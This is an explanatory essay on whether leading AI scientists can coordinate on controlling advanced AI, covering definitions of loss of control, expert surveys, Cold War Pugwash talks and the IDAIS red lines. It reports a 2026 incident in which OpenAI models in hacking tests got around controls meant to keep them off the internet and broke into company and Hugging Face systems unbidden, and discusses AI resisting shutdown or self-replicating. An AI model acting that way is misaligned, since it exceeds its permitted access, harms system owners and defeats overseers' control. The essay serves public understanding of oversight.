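# Can the world's leading AI scientists coordinate on controlling advanced AI? What they have tried, and how other sciences organised agreement

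## What it would mean for AI scientists to coordinate

Coordination among AI scientists means that the researchers who build or study the most capable AI systems act together to keep those systems under human control. Scientists in other fields have coordinated before, as when physicists campaigned over nuclear weapons, biologists limited their own experiments, and atmospheric scientists helped bring about treaties on ozone and climate. AI scientists have tried similar things, especially since 2023, with open letters, shared research agendas and international panels. Their position is awkward because the people who know the technology best are spread over universities, competing companies and rival states, and many of them are paid to build the systems they worry about.

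### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The systems that qualify change with every new generation of models, which makes rules harder to write. Lawmakers have tried to identify them by the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports from developers of models trained with more than 10^26. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) point out in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that such thresholds need regular revision, because better algorithms achieve the same ability with less computation.

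Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that scientists drew up together, describes two ways this could happen. An AI system may actively undermine the measures meant to contain it, or people may passively hand over control and find no clear way to take it back.

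Experts define loss of control differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review written by independent experts for governments, reserves the term for cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines it more broadly, as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) looked for a common, workable definition in the AI literature and in other safety-critical industries, and found too little support for one. So two scientists who both call loss of control unlikely may be thinking of quite different events.

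Scientific consensus is broad agreement among the relevant experts on a question of fact. It leaves room for dissenters, and it doesn't settle what anyone should do. Coordination is people or organisations adjusting what they do because they expect others to do the same. Either can exist without the other. If every chief scientist privately thought that AI development was moving too fast, but each carried on because the others did, they would have consensus without coordination. Two companies whose scientists disagree about the danger could still agree to tell each other about accidents.

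### Who the leading AI scientists are, and what they can decide

The big international reviews give a fair idea of who the leading AI scientists are, though nobody keeps an official list. The contributors to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) include Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, Bernhard Schölkopf of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal chairs the project.

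University researchers like these can choose what to study, publish what they find, sign any statement they like and advise governments. They can't stop the training of a frontier model, because they aren't the ones training it. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, writes in the essay *An Alien Mind* (2026) that progress in AI, including progress in algorithms, tends to follow access to computing power. Few universities can pay for the computing power that a frontier model needs. Academics also depend on AI companies for much of what they know about the newest systems.

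Scientists at AI companies work directly on those systems. At OpenAI, people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). A chief scientist can therefore push to hold a model back and has a decent chance of succeeding, at least for a while. An ordinary researcher can raise an alarm, refuse a project or leave.

Scientists who leave a company may have more influence than it seems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says he asks new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He reports that after a few such messages the other firms become much more interested in that practice. This is his own, flattering account, but it is plausible in a field where every company wants the same few people. Company scientists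 can't decide how their rivals behave, though, and competition limits how long one firm will hold back alone. Pachocki promises that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" and in the same sentence calls for broader interventions.

Chinese scientists also work in universities and companies, with much the same powers. Some of them work closer to the state than most of their Western colleagues do. Britain, Japan, Canada and several other countries have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test models and study their risks. China had no official national institute in early 2025, but Scholefield and colleagues list five Chinese organisations that between them did similar work:

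- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to a government ministry
- TC260, a committee that writes national standards
- Shanghai AI Lab
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the Institute for AI International Governance

A scientist in a body of this kind may have access to officials that most American professors lack, and probably has less freedom to contradict the government in public. Even with such access, no scientist in Beijing, London or San Francisco has the authority to commit a state to anything.

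Even scientists governments employ for this purpose work within limits that others set. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that the mandate of South Korea's safety institute includes loss of control, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation focuses on cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

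### Four kinds of agreement

Scientists can agree on the facts, on what to ask for in public, on how they will behave, and on rules that bind other people. Each kind of agreement is harder than the one before, because it requires more of those who agree and depends more on people who took no part in making it.

Agreement on facts requires little more than time and argument. In July 2026, a United Nations panel of 40 scientists and experts serving in a personal capacity released a preliminary assessment of AI. The panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. According to the UN (2026), the panel's job is to give governments evidence. It has no power to make decisions. The *International AI Safety Report* works in a similar way and makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Department of Industry's page on it (2026).

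Even on factual questions, AI scientists agree more about the direction in which AI is developing than about where it will lead. Expert opinion on a central question, how likely loss of control is, "varies greatly", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence*, published in October 2026, finds only "weak plausibility" for such scenarios, though it recommends that governments keep monitoring the abilities that could lead to them.

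In a public demand, people sign their names to a request. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) lists Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, of the company Safe Superintelligence, among the signers. Signing can annoy an employer or look foolish ten years later, but the signers could continue the same work.

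An agreement on the scientists' own conduct requires them to give something up. The classic example is from 1974, when a group of prominent molecular biologists put off certain gene-splicing experiments and asked colleagues around the world to do the same until they understood the hazards better. In AI, the clearest examples from 2026 are of single companies restraining themselves. After a security incident in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, one stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Both companies gave something up, but these steps were not an agreement among scientists, because no one else promised anything in return.

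Rules that bind others have to come from somebody with the authority to make them. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of frontier AI should identify, respond to and report. *The Loss of Control Playbook* connects this provision to an earlier expert document, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which mentioned the danger. Legislators turned a risk that experts had described into a duty for companies, including those whose scientists may think the risk is remote.

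This is much harder between states. A treaty binds the countries that join it, but negotiating and ratifying one takes years. Some researchers therefore prefer soft law, meaning voluntary codes, standards and declarations, which governments can adopt sooner and abandon without penalty. Scholefield and colleagues review proposals of both kinds and favour a treaty under which a network of safety institutes could halt the development of a model whose risks it judged unacceptable.

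Agreement on the facts can be important to the other three kinds, but it doesn't always have to come first. Scholefield and colleagues cite Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis's view that shared scientific understanding was a "precondition for progress" on climate change and biodiversity. But California and the EU both wrote loss of control into their rules while experts still disagreed about how likely it was, probably because these rules cost little. A duty to assess a risk or report an incident makes sense even if the risk is small, whereas a long halt to training would cost companies and governments so much that they would want far firmer agreement on the facts first.

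### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human had directed them to do so, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot". In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The OpenAI incident doesn't meet the strict definition of loss of control, because the tests ran with reduced safeguards and staff found and contained the activity. But AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision,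 took serious actions that nobody had authorised.

The companies expect to hand much of AI research to such agents. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. As of May, Anthropic's AI model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) warns that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for" and might raise the risk of losing control.

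People still choose the direction of research at both companies. At OpenAI, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. The company admits it does not yet know how to get safely to full self-improvement, and Pachocki believes no lab has solved alignment (getting AI to do the right thing by human standards) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI's target date is about fifteen months away. An agreement among human researchers will matter less once machines do most of the research. The UN panel fears that clear evidence may come too late to act on.

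### Four questions for judging an attempt

Open letters, panels, pledges and pauses are hard to compare with one another. Four questions make it easier:

1. Who agreed? The number of names matters less than whether they include people who can carry out what they are agreeing to, and people from competing companies and countries.
2. To what? A text that everyone can sign may be one that each signer reads differently.
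3. What did it cost them? People who give up money, time or a lead over rivals are more believable than people who give up nothing.
4. What changed afterwards? The test is what laboratories and governments did, compared with what they would probably have done anyway.

Anthropic's calls for restraint in 2026 illustrate the questions of who agreed and what they wanted. The calls began as the position of one American company. In June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In November, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", and proposed legislation to slow it down. A mechanism for pausing, an actual pause and a slowdown are different proposals, and someone who supports one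 may well oppose another.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead, and Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that the company had delayed training. Outsiders have also noticed that Anthropic could benefit from its June appeal. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, notes that the appeal came days after Anthropic reportedly filed to sell shares to the public at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. The timing gives sceptics in rival countries a reason to discount the warning, though it doesn't prove anything about motive.

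The changes have been mixed. Outside evaluators have begun work inside Anthropic, but in November a group cited in ABC News's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) found that the company was developing its AI systems twice as fast as the year before.

A restriction can reduce work on one AI model without much reducing the total. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. Researchers moved their work to other models, where computing use rose by about 85 percent of the amount Astra had lost, so the total hardly changed.

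## Finding out what AI scientists believe

Anyone who wants AI scientists to act together needs to know what they believe. Open letters are a poor guide because the people who sign them already agree with them. Surveys also reach people who would never sign a letter, but the results depend on who answers, how the questions are worded and how the organisers combine the answers. In AI surveys, each of these can make the headline figure several times larger or smaller.

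### Whom to ask

Nobody has a complete list of AI scientists, so survey organisers write to everyone who has published in certain places, poll the members of a professional society, or pick a panel by hand.

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, sent the best-known survey to around 20,000 people who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report 2,778 responses, which they count as 15 percent of the people they contacted. The answers are now three years old, a long time in AI. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025, when the 2023 results appeared in a journal.

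With a response rate of 15 percent, the survey may have over-represented worried researchers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to doubt that this explains the results. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk, and the organisers paid respondents about $50 each. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5 percent chance of human extinction or something about as bad, the same as the whole group. Activists therefore probably didn't dominate the responses, but nobody knows what the other 85 percent think. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the results, suggested inviting perhaps 4,000 authors at random and paying them $100 each.

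The most prominent scientists may be the hardest to reach. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a similar survey from 2019 in which respondents had weaker citation records than non-respondents and were more likely to work in universities. But Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to estimates of very bad outcomes, so famous researchers may not think very differently from other researchers.

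The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, polled its community for a report on the future of the field and received 475 answers (AAAI, 2025). Academics gave 67 percent of the answers and corporate researchers 19 percent. About a fifth of the respondents were students. A poll like this is more useful for learning what the field at large thinks than what the people who run frontier projects think.

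Hand-picked panels can include those people. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month since June 2025. The membership figures in *Introducing LEAP* add up to 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Twenty of the industry members work for five leading AI companies. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. Computer scientists make up less than a quarter of the experts, so the panel's median answer doesn't quite represent the views of AI scientists.

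### What wording does

Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task that people do, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The format of the question also changed the answers. When respondents had to name the year in which the chance for tasks would reach 50 percent, they put it 17 years away, but when they had to give probabilities for years that the organisers had chosen, their answers implied 34 years.

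Questions about risk have the same problem. One group in 2023 estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and their median was 5 percent. Another group estimated the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10 percent. The second estimate should not be higher than the first, since loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster. Part of the explanation is that people tend to give round numbers, so a small difference between the groups was enough to double the median. In the first group, 47 percent gave an answer of at least 10 percent, compared with 51 percent in the second.

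Grace and colleagues describe a much bigger effect in an experiment where college graduates estimated the risk from AI in two formats, one of which gave the odds of some unlikely events as examples. The two sets of answers differed by a factor of nearly a million. AI researchers are more used to numbers and probably less suggestible, but it would still be unwise to read much into the difference between 3 and 5 percent.

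Professional forecasters have also misreported what their questions measured. LEAP's organisers first reported that experts gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23 percent chance. The question had asked what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that a rapid-progress scenario best matched the world, which is different from asking how likely that scenario is. Readers pointed this out in November 2025, and the institute corrected its text.

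### One number for many opinions

Suppose ten experts gave these invented estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe, in percent: 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 30 and 80. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, is 5, and the mean is 14.4. A journalist could truthfully use the same answers to report that experts see a one in twenty chance of catastrophe, or about a one in seven chance. The answer of 80 accounts for more than half of the mean. Without it, the mean drops to 7.1, while the median stays at 5.

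Real answers are much like those of the ten invented experts. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years was 5 percent, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4 percent. Forty-one percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, as do four of the invented experts.

The median better describes a typical expert, but it doesn't reflect how worried the most worried people are. It would stay at 5 percent if the 80 percent estimate rose to 99 percent. The mean suits a decision-maker who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right. An organiser needs the whole list, because six of these ten people put the risk at 5 percent or less and might reject an appeal that treats disaster as likely.

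Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, discusses another method, the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to very small and very large probabilities. If two experts give 1 and 10 percent, their ordinary mean is 5.5 percent and their geometric mean is about 3.2. If the first expert gives 0.1 percent instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05, but the geometric mean falls to 1.0. The method fails on the invented list above because one answer of 0 makes the result 0, whatever the other nine people answer. Adamczewski had the same problem with the real data and chose the median, with "very low" confidence that it was an improvement. Adamczewski more firmly recommends showing the spread of answers. The middle half of the experts gave probabilities from 1 to 60 percent that machines could do all human work by 2048.

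### What the newest panels found

LEAP is the most useful source for 2026 because it surveys the same people repeatedly. In April and May they forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as a commercial AI system that can outperform a very good professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a one in four chance that it happens by 2039.

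In the next round, in May and June, the panel answered questions about catastrophe, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines as the death of more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. The panel answered once assuming that AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and once assuming that it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table compares their answers with older ones.

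| Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning authors, 2019 | Long-run effect of AI that outdoes people at every task is "extremely bad" | 2% | Grace and colleagues |
| AI authors, 2023 | The same | 5% | Grace and colleagues |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | Grace and colleagues |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 0.38% | Grace and colleagues |
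| LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress | AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress | The same | 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |

These figures don't show a trend, because both the people and the questions changed. But in the last two rows, the same experts see five times as much danger if AI advances quickly, so some of the disagreement about danger must come from disagreement about how fast AI will advance.

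A panel from late 2025 seems far more pessimistic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. After three rounds, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 types of risk at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if nobody added new safeguards. The highest figure was 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. By comparison, the median LEAP expert put the risk of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08 percent with slow progress and 1 percent with rapid progress.

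Different definitions probably explain most of this gap. Saeri and colleagues counted an event as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or did more than $100 billion of damage. LEAP's threshold works out at more than 800 million deaths. A severe cyberattack could meet the financial threshold without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues also report means, which a few very worried panellists can raise.

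How far to trust these estimates depends on the experts' record, which is mixed. In spring 2026, the median expert in LEAP's survey expected that by the end of the year AI could complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. A different group's forecasts for 2025 were about right on AI benchmark scores but too low on revenue, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Forecasts like these can be checked within a year, but nobody can check an estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 in time to learn from it.

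### When agreement is evidence

Agreement among experts is good evidence for a claim if they would probably have disagreed had it been false. If they all rely on the same misleading graph, they will all be wrong.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose all experts are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation r. Averaging n experts leaves (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of the error variance of a single expert. Averaging m fully independent experts would leave 1/m. Setting these equal gives the number of independent experts that the group is worth:

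m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation between experts' errors, r, is 0.3, then 100 experts provide as much information as about 3.26 independent ones, and 400 provide as much as about 3.31. The total never exceeds 1/r, here 3.33, however many experts are added. The 0.3 is only an illustration, since nobody can measure errors about an event that hasn't happened. But even a modest correlation makes a long list of names much weaker evidence.

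AI scientists could easily make the same mistakes because they learned from the same textbooks and go to the same few conferences. Where they trained seems to affect their forecasts. Survey respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI sooner than those who took theirs in North America.

Researchers' views also vary with their employer. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on 25 long interviews. Researchers at frontier companies regularly discussed AI systems that improve themselves, and their superiors encouraged these discussions. Academics were consistently sceptical. Company researchers may know more, because they see the newest systems first. They may also be swayed by often hearing the same arguments from people who decide on their promotion. It is hard for outsiders to tell which explanation is right.

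LEAP, by contrast, found few differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. When its organisers compared these groups in pairs on many questions, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, not far above what chance would produce. This counts against the idea that profession determines belief, but it is weaker evidence about frontier companies, whose staff are a small part of the industry group.

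Experts' views may also reflect their social circles. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, and most of the safety researchers among them came through a single fellowship in Cambridge. People who fear AI are also more likely to go into safety research in the first place, so near-unanimity among safety researchers partly reflects who chose to enter the field.

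An organiser can partly fix this by choosing experts from different groups. If 100 experts come from two groups of 50, with a correlation of 0.3 inside each group and none between them, they give as much information as about 6.4 independent experts, nearly twice as many as before. Twenty sceptical academics would therefore add more to a panel of company scientists than another hundred company scientists. It also helps to record everyone's first answer before discussion, because reading one another's reasons clears up misunderstandings but makes the final answers less independent.

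### What the disagreement is about

Two scientists can give very different risk estimates because they disagree about when powerful AI will arrive, whether people could control it, or how governments would respond. Even if they agree on all three, they may want different policies. A single number for risk does not show where they disagree.

AI scientists disagree sharply about when AGI will arrive. In Field's survey, 42 percent agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Van der Weij noted that 76 percent of respondents to the AAAI poll thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Meanwhile, heads of frontier companies were forecasting human-level or better AI within a few years. Someone who expects AGI in 2080 can accept every argument about its dangers and still see no reason to hurry. This disagreement should shrink as the predicted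 dates pass. The AAAI poll predates most of the progress of the past two years, so its respondents may already have changed their minds.

Disagreement about control is more persistent. Field found that respondents fell into two clusters, those who saw AI as a tool that its owners could always switch off and those who saw future AI as an agent that might resist. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.93 for the statement that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, and safety researchers averaged 1.29. But the two groups were close on whether advanced AIs would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, averaging 3.35 and 3.71. Much of the disagreement seems to be about whether people could still control AIs that had such drives.

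However, Field surveyed very few safety researchers. All nine of their average scores are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven answered these questions. The bigger 2023 survey is a more reliable guide to AI researchers' views. Its respondents read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that a very capable AI system would follow its instructions to the letter and miss what people meant. Fifty-four percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But in general they didn't think it was more valuable to work on now.

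Some of the scepticism may come from unfamiliarity. Sixty-three percent of Field's respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. The least concerned people knew the least about such ideas. Field concludes that explaining the concepts would help. It might, but worried people also read more about what worries them, and a survey taken at one time can't show whether the knowledge or the worry came first.

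Most AI researchers want safety research to get more priority, but they disagree about how fast AI should progress. In 2023, 70 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. When asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35 percent chose slower, 27 percent the current speed and 39 percent faster. Field found that 77 percent thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including many who also thought people overstate those risks. The company and university researchers interviewed in 2026 agreed that automating AI research was a high-priority danger. They doubted that red lines (things AI must never do or be used for) would work, and preferred requirements for openness.

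On these numbers, an organiser could probably find a majority for a joint safety research programme now, but would have a much harder time finding one for slowing down, at least among the authors who answered in 2023.

### Bringing opponents together

If experts disagree mainly because they haven't heard each other's arguments, bringing them together to discuss those arguments should narrow the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this twice.

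In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted threats to humanity, with incentives to be accurate and to write reasons that would improve other people's forecasts. After months of this, the two groups still disagreed about AI. The AI experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent, about eight times the superforecasters' median.

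In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about the danger. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group were all specialists in the subject, while the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. They discussed the arguments and looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the danger by 2100. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Many participants didn't attribute even these small changes to the discussions.

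The organisers then tested several explanations for the stalemate. Each side could describe the other's arguments well enough, so misunderstanding wasn't the main cause. The two sides largely agreed about what would happen by 2030 but disagreed about the decades after that, and about more basic matters such as how readily to believe that the world will change beyond recognition. One of the most useful questions the organisers found for narrowing the disagreement was whether independent testers would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' own forecasts implied that learning the answer would close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap.

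Twenty-two people are a small sample, and they argued before most of today's AI systems existed. Events may change people's minds more than arguments do. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked 264 experts and superforecasters to rate, on a ten-level scale, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. The experts' average rose by 0.20 of a level and the superforecasters' by 0.39, which brought the two groups closer. But after nine months of fast progress, 74 percent of the participants were still within one level of their first answer.

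The sceptics and the concerned group of 2023 came close to agreeing on one question. When asked about the risk over the next thousand years from a wider range of harms, including a collapse in population or well-being, the sceptics gave a median of 30 percent and the concerned group 40 percent. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) calls this one of the study's most thought-provoking results. Many of the sceptics seem to accept that AI could end very badly, but to expect that people will have much longer to prevent it.

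## Keeping scientists from rival countries in contact

An anonymous survey can show that scientists in Beijing and Berkeley have the same worry. To act on it together, they have to talk and be able to keep talking when their governments are on bad terms. Physicists faced this problem in the Cold War and used what diplomats call Track II dialogue, unofficial talks between experts from different countries who cannot commit their governments to anything.

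### How Pugwash worked

The best-known talks of this kind are the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. They began in 1957 in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia, two years after Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell signed a manifesto against nuclear war. The philanthropist Cyrus Eaton, who was born there, hosted 22 scientists from ten countries. According to CNRS News, the countries included all five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

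The participants met in private and spoke only for themselves, so a scientist could suggest an idea without anyone taking it for an official offer, and could later drop it without embarrassment. The Nobel Prize website's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* says this gave the talks a candour and continuity that official negotiations seldom had. Many participants also advised their governments or had held high office, so ideas from the meetings soon reached policymakers.

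The Soviet state decided which of its scientists could travel. The Soviet Academy of Sciences ran the national Pugwash group, and the Communist Party had final approval of its members. A physicist who contradicted Moscow at a conference abroad might never get another exit visa, so Western participants could rarely be sure that a Soviet colleague was giving his own opinion. But this control was also useful, because the party might later listen to the scientists it trusted enough to send abroad.

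A government could also end contact altogether. The Chinese physicist Zhou Peiyuan attended the first conference, but China stopped taking part in the early 1960s and stayed away until the 1980s. Pugwash therefore had no Chinese participants when China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964.

### What Pugwash achieved

British Pugwash's *Pugwash history* says the network contributed to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The Pugwash conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The claim and the prize are weak evidence of what happened inside governments.

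The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that scientists and other campaigners did influence Soviet policy. One of his main cases is missile defence, which Soviet leaders in the mid-1960s tended to see as plainly good because it would save lives. American scientists argued at Pugwash and related meetings that it would make the arms race worse, because if one side builds a defence, the other has to assume it might work and so builds more missiles to get through. Soviet scientists came to accept this argument and took it home. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which put strict limits on their defences.

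That order of events is suggestive, but both governments had other reasons to accept limits, since missile defences were expensive and didn't work well. According to *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, the talks, if they had any effect, were necessary for Soviet negotiators to propose extensive limits, but probably not for the treaty itself, because the bargaining might have produced the same treaty anyway.

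In 1962 American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference proposed using sealed, automatic seismic stations, known as "black boxes", to detect secret underground nuclear tests. The idea reached Nikita Khrushchev within months, and he offered to accept a few of the stations on Soviet soil. But the 1963 test ban treaty didn't cover underground tests, so the stations weren't needed.

The publisher's summary of Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* acknowledges that many observers think the campaigners' influence was negligible. Officials in both countries tended to dismiss the scientists as "amateurs", according to Physics Today's review of the book. The evidence is also incomplete. Evangelista says the Soviet archives held less than one might hope, according to Russian Peace and Democracy's interview notes, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*. Later historians have filled some of the gaps. In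 a discussion published by ISSF, a forum for historians of international security, Evangelista acknowledges that newer studies describe the national Pugwash groups in far more detail than his book could.

Emanuel Adler, another political scientist, gave more of the credit to events inside the United States. His 1992 article on the origins of nuclear arms control describes an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share a view of how something works and what to do about it. In his account, such a community of American strategists and scientists developed the theory of arms control around 1960 and won over the Kennedy administration. The ideas then spread to the Soviet Union, partly through meetings like Pugwash. If Adler is right, international contact can spread an idea, but the idea first needs powerful supporters in at least one country.

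Evangelista's work helps explain why the same contact can have different effects in different countries. The Soviet system was hard for outsiders to get into, but a scientist the leader listened to could change policy quickly. In the United States, scientists could easily get a hearing but struggled to change policy, because Congress, the armed forces and industry could all obstruct a proposal.

The 1980s offer the best evidence that state-approved scientists could do more than repeat the state's opinions. After Ronald Reagan announced a plan for space-based missile defence, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov set up a committee of Soviet scientists inside the Academy. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* describes how Roald Sagdeev led several of its studies, which advised the Soviet Union not to copy the American programme and to rely on much cheaper countermeasures.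 Though fully official, the committee argued against a huge weapons project while opening talks with American scientists.

### Five dialogues on AI safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the closest thing to Pugwash in AI. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang started the series, and the non-profit Safe AI Forum organises it. Each meeting has produced a joint statement.

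| Date | Place | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | The need for coordinated action |
| 10–11 March 2024 | Aman Summer Palace, Beijing | Red lines |
| 5–8 September 2024 | Casa dei Tre Oci, Venice | Emergency plans and verification |
| 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai | Deception by AI systems |
| 17–19 April 2026 | Royal Society, London | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

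Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, which compares the series to Pugwash, says the first meeting was at Bletchley Park. The organisers, IDAIS, say it was at Ditchley Park. Noema probably confused it with the British government's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley a little later.

The 19 people who signed the statement at Ditchley were mostly professors and heads of non-profit groups. They said that coordinated action on safety research and governance was critical, and asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. No company agreed to that figure.

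In Beijing the group grew to include Geoffrey Hinton, the chief executive of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and ByteDance's head of research. They agreed on five red lines:

- **Replication or improvement:** No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
- **Power-seeking:** No AI system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- **Weapons:** No AI system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction.
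- **Cyberattacks:** No AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm.
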